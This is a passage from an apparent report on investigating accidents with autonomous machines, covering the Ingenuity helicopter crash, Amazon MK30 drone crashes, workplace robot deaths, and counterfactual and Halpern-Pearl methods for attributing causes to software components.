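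Mars has no satellite positioning, so the helicopter had to track its own movement. An inertial measurement unit sensed acceleration and rotation, an altimeter measured height, and a black-and-white camera photographed the ground below. *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025) describes how a Kalman filter, a standard method of weighing imperfect measurements by their reliability, combined all three into one estimate. The algorithm that used the pictures was conventional code rather than a learned component. *Profiling Near-Surface Winds on Mars Using Attitude Data from Mars 2020 Ingenuity* (2024) gives its name as MAVeN.

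A computer can calculate speed by adding up accelerations over time, but small errors accumulate. To correct them, the helicopter's software picked out distinctive points, such as pebbles, in a camera picture and looked for them again in the next one. At a height of 12 metres, if a point directly below shifts by one degree in a second, the helicopter is moving at about 0.2 metres per second. This calculation requires the distance to each point, which a single altimeter reading gives accurately enough only if the ground is roughly flat.

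If tracking stops, the helicopter has to rely on the inertial sensors. If the software's estimate of the helicopter's tilt is wrong by one degree, the software counts a small part of Martian gravity as sideways acceleration, and after 12 seconds its speed estimate is off by almost 0.8 metres per second.

NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* describes Ingenuity's sixth flight, in May 2021, when one lost picture caused the software to put the wrong times on all the later ones, and the helicopter began to sway back and forth. JPL had designed the software to stop using the camera just before touchdown, because dust raised by the rotors could block the camera's view. According to IEEE Spectrum, this let the helicopter land safely.

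### The last three flights

JPL planned up to five test flights of Ingenuity in 30 days. It designed the helicopter's navigation system for pebbly, flat ground, according to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024). Almost three years later Ingenuity was still flying, but it had reached a part of Jezero Crater covered in steep sand ripples with few visible features.

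On Flight 70, in December 2023, Ingenuity crossed the widest stretch of such sand it had flown over. Its chief engineer, Travis Brown, told a scientific meeting that the navigation system was "starting to struggle" but still within the range of earlier flights, SpaceNews reported. On Flight 71 the navigation trouble triggered an emergency landing. The helicopter touched down with a sideways speed of about 2.5 metres per second, five times what JPL had designed it for, but showed no sign of damage.

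Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop to check the helicopter's systems and photograph the area. The helicopter climbed to 12 metres, hovered for 4.5 seconds and began its descent 19 seconds after take-off. About a second later, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. Even a vertical flight depends on tracking, because the helicopter must detect sideways drift to correct it. By 32 seconds after take-off, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped transmitting.

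In the scenario JPL considers most likely, the helicopter came down moving sideways at high speed and hit the slope of a ripple hard. The impact made it pitch and roll, which overloaded the spinning blades. All four snapped about a third of the way from the tip. The damaged rotor then shook so violently that the rest of one blade tore off at the root, and it drew so much power that communications were lost.

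### An investigation without a flight recorder

Engineers from JPL and AeroVironment, a drone manufacturer that had helped build the helicopter, investigated the crash. "You don't have any black boxes or eyewitnesses," said Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot. The engineers had the data the helicopter sent during the flight and the pictures they received after regaining contact the next day. To inspect the blades, they turned the rotor slowly and photographed its shadow on the sand. In February, Perseverance took a picture from a distance that showed part of a blade lying about 15 metres from the helicopter. The engineers presented their findings in December 2024, and JPL later published the full technical report.

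Different evidence supports each step of the scenario. The flight data show that the navigation system had too few surface features to track. The engineers inferred the helicopter's sideways speed from marks in the sand, which show that it bounced and ploughed through the surface. The matching breaks suggest that all four blades were under similar loads, and a structural analysis also indicated that they had failed at a weak point. The engineers therefore dropped their first theory, that the blades had struck the ground.

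The order of events at landing is the least certain part. Grip said there wasn't enough information to work it out fully. Fatigue, or unnoticed damage from Flight 71, could have broken the blades just before touchdown instead of just after.

The timing of the radio loss may help decide between JPL's scenario and the alternative. In JPL's scenario, communications failed after the impact. But NASA's *Flight 72 Status Update*, written soon after the flight, reported that the link ended before touchdown, and heise online's *Crash of the Mars helicopter Ingenuity* puts the loss at one metre above the ground. Taken literally, these reports fit the alternative better. They are only weak evidence against JPL's version, because the last data may never have reached the rover and a height estimate isn't exact over sloping ground.

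As with Cruise, the organisations that built Ingenuity also paid for or carried out the inquiry. AeroVironment made the rotor blades, so it had some interest in whether fatigue was to blame. But the engineers disclosed that possibility themselves, and no injured person or regulator was waiting for the answer. Their conclusion also deserves some trust because two earlier flights over similar terrain had the same navigation trouble.

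### Beyond the design, and beyond what the camera could record

NASA's *Ingenuity’s View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* gives the likely root cause as featureless terrain "which the navigation system was not designed for", which is a deployment gap because the helicopter was operating outside its design conditions. Grip gives the root cause as "degraded navigation due to visually bland terrain", possibly combined with steep slopes. This wording describes a limit of information, since software can't track features that the camera hasn't recorded.

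The two descriptions are compatible. The deployment gap explains why the helicopter was over ground where its navigation didn't work, and the missing information explains why the navigation didn't work there. The helicopter probably wouldn't have crashed in this way if it had stayed over pebbly ground, and the same software would probably have landed it safely in the same place if the sand had been strewn with rocks.

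JPL would have learned little from more testing before launch, because engineers already understood that vision systems rely on the ground having enough visual texture. *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019) noted this weakness and named a Martian dune field as a place without enough texture.

The limit applies to Ingenuity's camera, not to flying over sand in general. Ground that looks smooth in a 640-by-480-pixel image might show usable texture in a sharper one. A radar that measures speed directly needs no texture, though the one that helped land Perseverance was far too heavy for Ingenuity. To attribute the crash to an intrinsic limit, investigators would have to show that no sensor light enough for Ingenuity could have worked over the sand, and the published findings don't address that question.

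JPL's engineers recommended better navigation over terrain with few features, which implies that they expect to improve it. An essay in The Space Review predicted that the problem would be "relatively easy to overcome". Some of the work on a successor addresses a different part of the problem, the need for flat ground. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024) presents navigation for a larger helicopter that could fly over cliffs, craters and steep slopes, although its camera would still need visible features to track.

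If fatigue broke the blades, that would also be a deployment gap, because the helicopter would have outlasted its planned life rather than left its planned terrain. But the remedy would be stronger blades, since better navigation doesn't prevent fatigue.

A "deployment gap" need not imply blame. Ingenuity's operators worked alongside its designers and chose to go beyond the design, whereas the driver in Delray Beach used Autopilot on a type of road Tesla hadn't designed it for and may not have known. That choice gave Ingenuity's team 72 flights instead of the planned five, and more than 30 times the planned distance. In Tech Briefs' *Genuine Ingenuity*, Brown describes how the team deliberately pushed the helicopter's limits in its final months to collect data for future designs. The crash put nobody at risk, and the aircraft it destroyed had long since completed its mission.

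The decision that led to Ingenuity's loss was to cross the sand, not to make Flight 72. The helicopter was already sitting among the ripples after Flight 71's emergency landing, and leaving it there would also have ended its flying. JPL could reasonably choose to cross the sand again with a helicopter that had already met its goals, but a company flying over houses could not reasonably take the same kind of risk.

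### Amazon's drones that shut down in the air

Amazon's Prime Air service uses the MK30, a drone with six propellers that takes off vertically and cruises like an aeroplane. It drops packages weighing up to five pounds from about 13 feet. It began customer deliveries in Arizona and Texas in November 2024.

On 16 December 2024, an MK30 drone dropped a package at a mock house on Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. It returned to its landing pad, but cut power to its propellers at 217 feet and fell. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet. No one was hurt.

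The NTSB attributed one of the crashes to "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power, according to *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, RecallCheck's copy of the agency's record. The agency didn't name the sensor, the weather or any missing part in its statement of probable cause.

Those details come from a Bloomberg report, which Claims Journal republished as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). Bloomberg reviewed NTSB documents and wrote that false lidar readings made the software register a landing. The update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain, and the drones had been flying in light rain. Other outlets, including DroneDJ (2025), repeated this account, but they relied on Bloomberg and so don't confirm it independently.

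The role of rain is disputed. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. Both accounts cite the NTSB. One may rely on a weather station and the other on what Amazon told investigators, in which case a light local shower could explain the difference. For now, rain is best treated as a possible trigger. The false altitude is much better established because the NTSB included it in its probable cause.

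Bloomberg also reported that Amazon had removed the squat switches used on the MK30's predecessor, the MK27. These were two metal prongs under the drone that were pushed in when it touched the ground. Three unnamed people described the switches, and one of them said the MK27's software confirmed a landing only if at least two of three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, indicated one. Under that rule, a false lidar reading alone couldn't have stopped the motors at 200 feet, because nothing would have been pressing on the prongs.

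Amazon called the report misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She also said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, and that the drone was safer than its predecessors. She has a point about the assumption, because the MK30 is a different aircraft and nobody has published a test of it with those sensors fitted. But she acknowledged that Amazon removed them, and whatever replaced them didn't stop two drones from shutting down in the air.

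The crashes show a design gap, whether or not the switches would have been the best remedy. A wrong altitude reading was enough to turn off every motor, just as one wrong angle-of-attack reading was enough to activate MCAS on the 737 MAX. The software could have rejected a sudden drop from 200 feet to zero, or checked the lidar against another measure of height. Kudrna said Amazon had since begun using several sensor inputs so that an errant lidar reading couldn't cause an accident.

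It is harder to say whether there was a testing gap. Amazon was testing the new software at a closed range, where the fault appeared before it could hurt anyone. Prime Air crashes drones there fairly often, partly because its staff try to provoke failures. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes an accident that February in which staff had put a cart in the delivery area and flown another drone above the MK30. But in December the drones were making routine landings. Engineers could have fed the software a false lidar reading in simulation first, which might have saved both aircraft.

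Drones in commercial service may have had a related weakness. In January 2025 Amazon paused its commercial flights because dust near Phoenix could interfere with the altitude sensors. The company said this could produce inaccurate data in "extremely rare cases", and that the December crashes weren't the primary reason for the pause. The FAA approved changes to the altitude-sensing system on 12 March, and deliveries resumed in April.

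### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two MK30 drones on delivery flights hit a mobile crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about 1.25 miles from their base. The following sequence comes from the factual reports on both drones, which are available on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that copies the agency's records.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:30 | Crane arrives at the building site |
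| 6:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstructions |
| 7:30 to 8:00 | Crane operator raises the crane |
| 9:47:24 | First drone climbs and then leaves the base |
| 9:49:03 | Its data stop at about 200 feet, 150 feet west of the crane |
| 9:56:25 | Second drone climbs and leaves the base |
| 9:58:04 | Second drone starts to drop from about 200 feet |
| 9:58:08 | Contact ends at about 60 feet, 160 feet east of the crane |

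The planned route was at about 200 feet. The crane's operator estimated that the crane reached 197 feet, which would have left almost no room above it. He thought the drones had struck it lower down, at 150 to 165 feet.

FLYING noted that it was unclear whether the second drone had begun to descend before it hit the crane. The drone's track suggests that it descended afterwards. It was flying east and was already past the crane when the track ended, and it had lost about 145 feet in four seconds, which looks more like a fall than a controlled descent.

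The first collision fits a deployment gap, because Amazon's crews scanned for obstacles twice a day, in the morning and around midday, and the crane went up between scans. It had stood on the route for almost two hours when the first drone hit it. A third scan at 9 a.m. would probably have found it. Amazon couldn't rely on an official warning either, since US rules generally require builders to notify the FAA only of structures over 200 feet, or of lower ones near an airport.

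The second collision also happened because Amazon didn't hold all flights on that route as soon as it lost contact with the first drone. The second drone took off more than seven minutes after the first one's data had stopped. The factual reports don't explain why it launched, or whether anyone at the base knew by then that the first drone was down. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, argued that two crashes into the same obstacle pointed to a "systemic problem". The seven-minute gap supports that view better than the police's description of the drones as flying "back to back", which DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) quotes.

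The factual reports also don't cover whether the drones' own sensors detected the crane. Amazon designed the MK30 to make what the company calls a safe contingent landing when it meets an unexpected obstacle, using onboard perception to find a clear spot. If the sensors missed the crane's thin lattice, the perception system also had a weakness, and more frequent scans would only have compensated for it. Investigators would need the perception logs to tell whether the drones failed to detect the crane or detected it too late.

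Amazon stopped its Arizona deliveries the day after the collisions and resumed them a day later, after finishing an internal review, Shepardson (2025) reported for Reuters in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*. According to *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, the review found no fault in the system, and Amazon introduced extra visual inspections for moving obstructions. These details rest on Amazon's own account. The finding is also narrow, because a system can work as its makers intended and still depend on an obstacle map that is three hours old.

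The NTSB hadn't published a probable cause for either collision by late August 2026. An MK30 hit another thin obstacle on 18 November 2025, when it clipped an internet cable while climbing away from a customer's back garden in Waco, Texas. It then made a safe contingency landing. The FAA opened an inquiry, but the NTSB called the incident a "non-action event" and declined to investigate.

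## Robots in workplaces

In 1979, a robot arm at a US car plant struck and killed a worker, then kept working for half an hour before anyone found the body. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identifies this as the country's first robot-related death. Most workplace robots since then have also been fixed machines that repeat a programmed sequence behind a barrier. When one kills someone, investigators ask how the person came to be within its reach. They seldom need to ask why the robot moved, which they did have to ask about the Cruise robotaxi.

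### OSHA inspections and FACE investigations

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety law in the United States. Employers must report a work-related death to OSHA within eight hours. Its inspectors look for violations of safety standards, for which it can fine employers. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, so inspectors apply general ones. The most relevant standards cover guarding, which keeps people away from moving parts, and lockout, which means cutting a machine's power and locking the switch so nobody can restart it while someone is working inside.

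OSHA also publishes short accident summaries. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* reproduces one from 2018. A 63-year-old employee entered a robot cell (the enclosed area where robots work) to adjust a sensor, then told the operator to restart the equipment to check the repair. The employee watched the three robots complete two cycles. During the third, the employee stepped into one robot's station, and its arm came down and struck the employee's head. The summary doesn't explain why the employee entered the station or mention any barrier around it.

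OSHA regulates employers, not the design of the robots they buy, so its inspectors have good reason to focus on what the employer could have done differently.

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) is a research institute and can't fine anyone. Its Fatality Assessment and Control Evaluation programme (FACE) investigates selected deaths to find ways to prevent similar ones, which is much the same purpose as the NTSB's. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, explain that seven state health or labour departments do the same work under agreements with NIOSH. The investigations are anonymous and voluntary, so FACE depends on employers' willingness to let investigators in.

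### A death at a die-casting plant, 1984

NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, from its first FACE investigation of a robot-related death, describes a plant where a hydraulic robot took metal castings out of a die-casting machine, dipped them in a cooling tank and put them into a trimming press. The robot repeated a 27-step program about once a minute. A safety rail with an interlocked gate, which stops the machine when someone opens it, enclosed part of the area, but the rail left a 32-inch gap at one end and a 19-inch gap at the other.

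On 21 July 1984 an operator with 15 years' experience entered a robot's work area while the robot was running. The back end of the robot pinned him against a steel safety pole. The robot stalled when it met his body but kept pressing on his chest. A colleague at the next machine heard an air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look. Other workers struggled with the robot's hand-held controller, and the director of manufacturing freed the operator with a controller from another robot. He died five days later.

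The medical examiner notified a federal product-safety agency, which told NIOSH. With the employer's cooperation, NIOSH sent an epidemiologist, a safety engineer and a mechanical engineer to the plant for two days in August. They filmed the robots at work and interviewed managers, operators, the worker who found the victim, the union president and the rescuers. They had no recording of the accident and no autopsy, so they couldn't establish how or why the victim had gone in. He had an air gun with him, and several colleagues thought he had been clearing scrap metal off the floor.

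The investigators wrote that the major factor in the accident "may have been the behavior of the victim". He had finished the manufacturer's course on the robot three weeks earlier, and colleagues had warned him about going inside the rails while it was running. But the investigators' first recommendation was to use fences instead of rails. They also warned that steel posts like the one at the plant, meant to restrict the arm if it goes out of control, can create places where a person gets trapped. They also recommended refresher training, strict enforcement of safety rules, and supervisors who know that experienced operators can become bored or overconfident.

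In an alert that December, NIOSH explained the same death differently. The robot had trapped the man behind the working zone of its arm, in an area he had apparently presumed to be safe. In this account he had misunderstood the hazard, whereas the first report emphasised that he had ignored his training. The evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the fence the employer put up afterwards to close the gaps would have kept him out in either case. Since the company could have built it before the accident, the missing barrier explains the death at least as much as the man's behaviour does.

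### Forty-one deaths, 1992 to 2017

Layne, a NIOSH researcher, looked for robot-related deaths in the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news reports and government files. The census had no separate code for robots, so he searched its written descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless", "autonomous" and "exoskeleton", and read each match to confirm that a robot was involved.

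The study found 41 robot-related deaths over 26 years. Stationary robots accounted for 34 and mobile robots for seven. In 32 cases, the description mentioned a robot hitting or catching the victim while moving under its own power. Twenty-four deaths (58.5%) occurred during maintenance. Of the 17 descriptions that specified the maintenance task, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

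Layne calls the maintenance share a lower bound, because some descriptions were too brief to mention maintenance. The share rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second, but this may only reflect better records, since the proportion of descriptions that named the type of robot also rose, from 53% to 91%. The total of 41 is probably also an undercount, because Layne didn't search for terms such as "manipulator" or "autonomous mobile robot".

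The number of deaths stayed fairly steady while robots became more common. That could mean each robot became safer, but Layne had no count of robots in use or hours worked near them, so he couldn't calculate a death rate.

Deaths are a small part of the harm. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents in Korea between 2009 and 2019 in which robots injured operators, 355 of them in manufacturing. The Korean and American figures can't be used to compare risk because they cover different outcomes.

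### A driverless forklift that started again

In 2015 a driverless forklift killed a dock coordinator at a water-bottling company in Washington State. The warehouse's laser-guided vehicles moved pallets and stopped when their sensors detected an obstruction. According to Schoonover and colleagues, a stopped vehicle sounded an alarm, then resumed by itself once the obstruction was gone. The manufacturer instructed workers to press the emergency stop before removing anything.

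The state's FACE investigators believe that the coordinator heard the alarm and tried to remove a piece of plastic from the forks without pressing the emergency stop. He was probably bending or kneeling beneath the raised forks, outside the area the sensors covered. When the plastic came away, the vehicle restarted and the forks came down on him.

The investigators recommended that employers adopt the manufacturer's safety requirements, train workers in them and check that workers follow them. NIOSH added in a summary that the death happened "despite engineering controls". In their recommendations, the investigators treated the accident as a failure in how the vehicle was deployed, but its design also seems to have been at fault. If the vehicle had required someone to press a button before it moved again, a worker who forgot the emergency stop would probably have survived. However, someone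 would then have to walk over to restart the vehicle after every false alarm.

The forklift, like the Cruise robotaxi and several of Waymo's cars, stopped when it should have and then moved again too soon.

### The Audita corpus

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, test a method of attributing responsibility among machines on simulated accidents. As a basis for the simulations, they compiled a larger collection of accident records and sorted its 42 entries by causal pattern.

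| Causal pattern | Entries |
|---|---|
| One wrong command | 11 |
| Omitted safeguard, such as lockout, guarding or a supervisor | 11 |
| Unexpected start-up during maintenance | 7 |
| Defeated protections, or commands blocked before they took effect | 6 |
| Several failures in combination | 6 |
| Error passed along a chain of delegation | 1 |

Du and Chen report that in every accident in the corpus with several failures, preventing any one of them would have prevented the accident. This makes sense in a factory, where a fence, an interlock and a lockout procedure should each be able to protect a worker, so an accident happens only when all of them fail or are missing.

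The finding may also partly reflect how investigators choose what to record. If either of two failures was enough to cause an accident, removing only one would not have prevented it, so investigators who apply the usual counterfactual test might leave one of them out.

Du and Chen compiled the 42 entries from OSHA summaries from 1984 to 2024, FACE reports, Layne's study and published lists of accident patterns, so the number of entries isn't the number of accidents. Layne's study alone covers 41 deaths, and some of these probably also appear in the OSHA summaries and FACE reports. The counts therefore don't show how often each pattern occurs.

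The OSHA summaries came from a search for the word "robot", and OSHA's *Accident Search Results* include an employee who died of natural causes. The Machine Record's *Employee Amputates Finger While Loading Robotic Weld Fixture* reproduces another OSHA summary, about a 2021 accident at a welding station. The station had no light curtain, a set of beams that stops the machine when a hand breaks them. The curtain should have protected the worker from the air-powered clamp that held the parts, so the robot may never have touched him. The search can also miss a driverless forklift if the summary doesn't call it a robot.

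Severity also affects which robot accidents OSHA learns about. Employers must report deaths, amputations, hospital admissions and lost eyes, but not collisions that cause no serious injury. Because OSHA's inspectors look for broken rules, they are more likely to record a missing lock than a weakness in the robot that no rule covers.

Layne counted deaths during maintenance, which could include a fall from a robot that was switched off. Du and Chen describe unexpected start-up as the most common fatal pattern in his study, but he didn't count start-ups.

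### Why these records say little about learned components

Omitted safeguards, unexpected start-ups and defeated protections make up 24 of the 42 entries. Most of these are deployment gaps, because the robots were running without the guarding, lockout or supervision that their safety relied on. Some could also be design gaps, for example if the company that built a robot cell left a hole in its fence.

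Layne wrote that most of the cases he studied appeared to involve traditional industrial robots. These robots follow a fixed program and don't need to recognise people, because a barrier is supposed to keep everyone out. A robot that works among people has to detect them and predict where they will go, and it increasingly uses learned components to do so. If an accident happens because the robot failed to recognise a kneeling worker, investigators may find every lock and guard in order.

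Existing accident records would also be a poor place to look for failures of learned components. An OSHA summary might describe a robot arm striking a worker in the same words whether the arm had followed a fixed program or a neural network had misread a camera image. The low number of known failures in workplace robots is therefore weak evidence that such failures are rare.

### Humanoid robots: questions before investigations

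No government agency appears to have published an investigation of an accident with a humanoid robot in 2025 or 2026. Investigations of accidents with wheeled robots are harder to identify, because investigators may file them under "forklift" or "vehicle".

Humanoid robots are starting to move out from behind barriers. In September 2026, Agility Robotics presented one designed to work close to people, which Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) called a milestone for the industry. That November, NIOSH asked the public which hazards of humanoid robots it should study first and how to test the robots' safety in realistic conditions. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026), the agency thinks experience with fixed industrial robots may not fully answer questions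 about humanoids. Comments are open until 22 February 2027.

The most specific public claims about danger come from a lawsuit by Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid developer Figure AI. He alleges that the company dismissed him after he warned executives that its robots could fracture a human skull. He also says that one robot malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure AI says it dismissed him for poor performance and calls his allegations false (Thubron, *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*). No official investigation has tested either account. Even if the refrigerator incident happened as Gruendel describes, Figure AI would not have had to report it to OSHA, because employers have no duty to report a malfunction when nobody is hurt.

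### Staged accidents and the ethical black box

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, have been rehearsing investigations of accidents with robots that interact closely with people. Their research programme, RoboTIPS, stages mock accidents in which volunteers play the victim, the witnesses and the investigators. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes plans for three mock accidents, involving an assisted-living robot, an educational toy robot and an autonomous vehicle.

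*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a later exercise with an upper-body exoskeleton, a wearable robot. One volunteer wore the device and acted out an accident with others. Volunteer investigators then interviewed the wearer and the witnesses and compared their testimony with data the robot had logged. They had to work out what had happened, why, and what changes would prevent it from happening again.

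The data came from what Winfield and Jirotka call an ethical black box, which logs a robot's data much as a flight recorder does for an aircraft. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) sets out the team's draft open standard for it. Such a recorder would have helped NIOSH in 1984, because it could have logged when the robot stalled against the operator. It wouldn't have shown why he entered the robot's work area, which is one reason the RoboTIPS investigators also interview witnesses.

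The exoskeleton exercise showed that investigators can combine testimony and robot data in this way, but it is weaker evidence that they would find the true cause of a real accident. Because the researchers wrote the scenario, they can check the investigators' answer against it. But in an exercise, the volunteers playing witnesses don't risk losing their jobs, and no manufacturer has a reason to withhold data. As in the Tempe crash, a log can show what a neural network detected but not why.

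## Finding which part failed: replay, substitution and causal models

Logs from an automated vehicle can show what each part of its software did before a crash, and often several parts did something wrong. To find out which mistakes mattered, engineers replay the event with one mistake corrected. If the crash no longer happens, it depended on that mistake. If it still happens, the mistake either made no difference or mattered only in combination with others.

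### Replay and substitution

Engineers first recover the logs and align them to one clock, because an error of a few tenths of a second can reverse the apparent order of two events. They then feed the recorded sensor data into the software version the vehicle was running and compare the output with what the software produced in the vehicle. If the two differ, the rerun hasn't reproduced the event, and experiments with it may not apply to the crash.

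Once the rerun matches, engineers check each stage's output against what was there, from perception through prediction and planning to control. To do this, people usually go through the camera and lidar recordings frame by frame and mark where every road user was. The first stage to go wrong is the obvious candidate for the cause, but a later stage may have been able to handle its error. Cruise's software, for instance, could brake for an object it hadn't recognised.

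Engineers use substitution to test whether a wrong output caused the failure. They replace it with the correct output, change nothing else and rerun the later stages. If the planner now brakes in time, the wrong output was a cause. They then restore the error and test the next suspected one.

The recorded sensor data no longer apply once the rerun vehicle behaves differently from the real one. If it brakes earlier, for example, its cameras are in positions from which nobody recorded anything. From then on, engineers have to either generate the sensor data with a simulator or skip perception and give the planner the positions of objects directly. They also have to assume how other road users would have responded.

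Substituting a perfect output for the network's can show that the crash depended on the network's error, but no real network is perfect. To show that the error came from a gap in the design rather than an intrinsic limit, engineers would have to substitute the output of something available at the time, such as a second sensor or a competing network. When Uber reran the Tempe crash, it substituted a whole new software version, so the rerun couldn't isolate the effect of any one change.

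### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A car is travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) towards a pedestrian who is crossing its lane. It can brake at 7 m/s², so it needs 20² / (2 × 7) = 28.6 metres to stop. If its software correctly predicts her path 4 seconds before it would hit her, when she is 80 metres away, the car stops with plenty of room.

Instead, the software recognises the hazard only 1.2 seconds before impact, when it is 24 metres away. It starts braking a second later, with 4 metres left. The impact speed v follows from v² = 20² − 2 × 7 × d, where d is the distance left for braking.

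| Correction | Distance left for braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 m | Impact at 18.5 m/s |
| Remove the delay | 24 m | Impact at 8 m/s |
| Correct the prediction, keep the delay | 60 m | Car stops |
| Correct both | 80 m | Car stops |

Correcting the prediction is enough to avoid the crash. Removing the delay only reduces the impact energy to less than a fifth, though that could well decide whether the pedestrian survives.

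The delay's role depends on how late the software recognised the hazard. If it did so at 30 metres, removing the delay would have prevented the crash, because the car needs only 28.6 metres to stop.

Suppose that 7 m/s² was a limit set in the software and the brakes could decelerate the car at 9 m/s². Raising the limit alone barely helps, since the car still hits her at 18.1 m/s. But if engineers raise the limit and remove the delay, the car stops in 22.2 metres, just short of her. Engineers who tried one correction at a time would conclude that neither the delay nor the limit caused the crash. The Tempe crash involved a similar combination of late prediction, delay and limited braking.

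### What the vehicle must record, and where a rerun can mislead

For a rerun that starts from the sensors, engineers need:

- the raw camera, lidar and radar data, with the time of each measurement
- the messages that passed between parts of the software
- the vehicle's position, speed, steering and braking
- the exact versions of the software, its neural networks, the map and the settings
- any random numbers the software used, and the order in which it processed its tasks

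Consumer cars rarely store all of this. Investigators of the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash had two seconds of detection data and a few low-resolution images.

Even complete records may not be enough for an exact rerun. Du and Chen, whose Audita method depends on exact replay, found that they had to run replays one at a time on an otherwise idle computer. When a computer processes several requests together, it may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding errors. These differences are tiny, but they can push a network's output across a threshold if it was already close.

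Some methods need less data because they rebuild the scene in a simulator from the recorded positions of the vehicle and nearby objects. But the simulator generates its own camera images, so an error caused by glare or dirt on the lens may not recur.

A rerun can also end in the same crash for a different reason. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes repeating a symptom from preserving the mechanism that caused it. Two collisions can come from different interactions between the same vehicles, so the paper also compares where the road users were in relation to the car's route, how the events unfolded and how the driving system responded. In one simulated case, the car collided with a road user in its path, but a language model guided only by the label "collision" generated a variant that led to a red-light violation instead.

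Cao and colleagues also gave the model a description of the mechanism to work from. The share of variants that strictly preserved the mechanism rose by 6.7 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. When they also counted borderline cases, the share rose by 10.6 points, which was significant. They list simulator instability among the remaining problems. Engineers therefore have good reason to compare a rerun's intermediate outputs with the logs, as well as its ending.

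### The definition of an actual cause

The most widely used formal account of causes in a single past event comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. It starts with a causal model M, a set of variables and equations that show how each variable depends on the others. A context u fixes the background conditions. Analysts then intervene by setting some variables to new values, and the equations determine what else changes.

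In Halpern's 2015 revision, a set of variables X having the values x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if three conditions hold. Here ⊨ means that a statement is true in the given model and context, and ¬ means "not".

1. (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. Both the supposed cause and the outcome really happened.
2. (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, for some other values x′ and some set W of other variables held at their actual values w. Changing X prevents the outcome while W stays as it was.
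3. X is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies the second condition.

The set W, called the witness, allows the definition to identify a cause even when a backup would have produced the same outcome. Suppose a driverless car's planner commands it to pull out, and it hits a cyclist. A remote agent had sent the same instruction, but it arrived when the car was already moving. Without the planner's command, the car would have pulled out on the agent's instruction and hit the cyclist anyway, so the command fails the simple counterfactual test. The definition lets an analyst hold fixed the fact that the agent's instruction had no effect. Removing the planner's command then prevents the crash, so the command was a cause.

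Finding sufficient causes is different from finding necessary ones. To find sufficient causes in the worked example, we can start with a faultless version of the car, which predicts the pedestrian's path in time, brakes without delay and can use the full 9 m/s², and then add faults to it. Late recognition alone wouldn't make this car crash, but late recognition combined with either the braking delay or the lower braking limit would. Each of these pairs is a sufficient cause.

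To find the necessary causes, the analyst starts from the real crash and removes faults until the crash no longer happens. Removing the late recognition prevents it, and so does removing both the delay and the braking limit. Removing only the delay doesn't, because the late recognition and the braking limit together still cause a crash.

Halpern and Hana Chockler introduced a measure of this in 2004, called the degree of responsibility. In its simplest form, a factor's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary cause that includes it. Late recognition has a responsibility of 1, and the delay and the braking limit have ½ each.

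The responsibility scores depend on how the analyst defines the outcome. If the outcome is "an impact faster than 10 m/s" instead of "a crash", removing the delay is enough to prevent it. The delay's responsibility rises to 1 and the braking limit's falls to 0, although the event is the same.

These scores needn't add up to 1, so they aren't shares of blame. If an attentive operator and Volvo's automatic brakes would each have prevented the Tempe crash, the operator's inattention and the disabled brakes both score 1.

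### Tests with neural controllers

Two papers from October 2026 apply these definitions to simulated cars steered by neural networks. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) looked for necessary causes (*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*). Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026) looked for sufficient ones (*Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*).

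Both teams used the simulators LiteRacer and MetaDrive, with the neural controller that comes with each. The car drives along a track with obstacles, which are the candidate causes. The researchers remove or move some of them, run the simulation again, and check whether the car still crashes at the same obstacle. They treat the neural controller as a black box.

With 19 obstacles, there are more than 500,000 possible combinations to remove, so the researchers make a limited number of random changes, use the results to estimate each obstacle's responsibility, and start their search with the highest-ranked obstacles.

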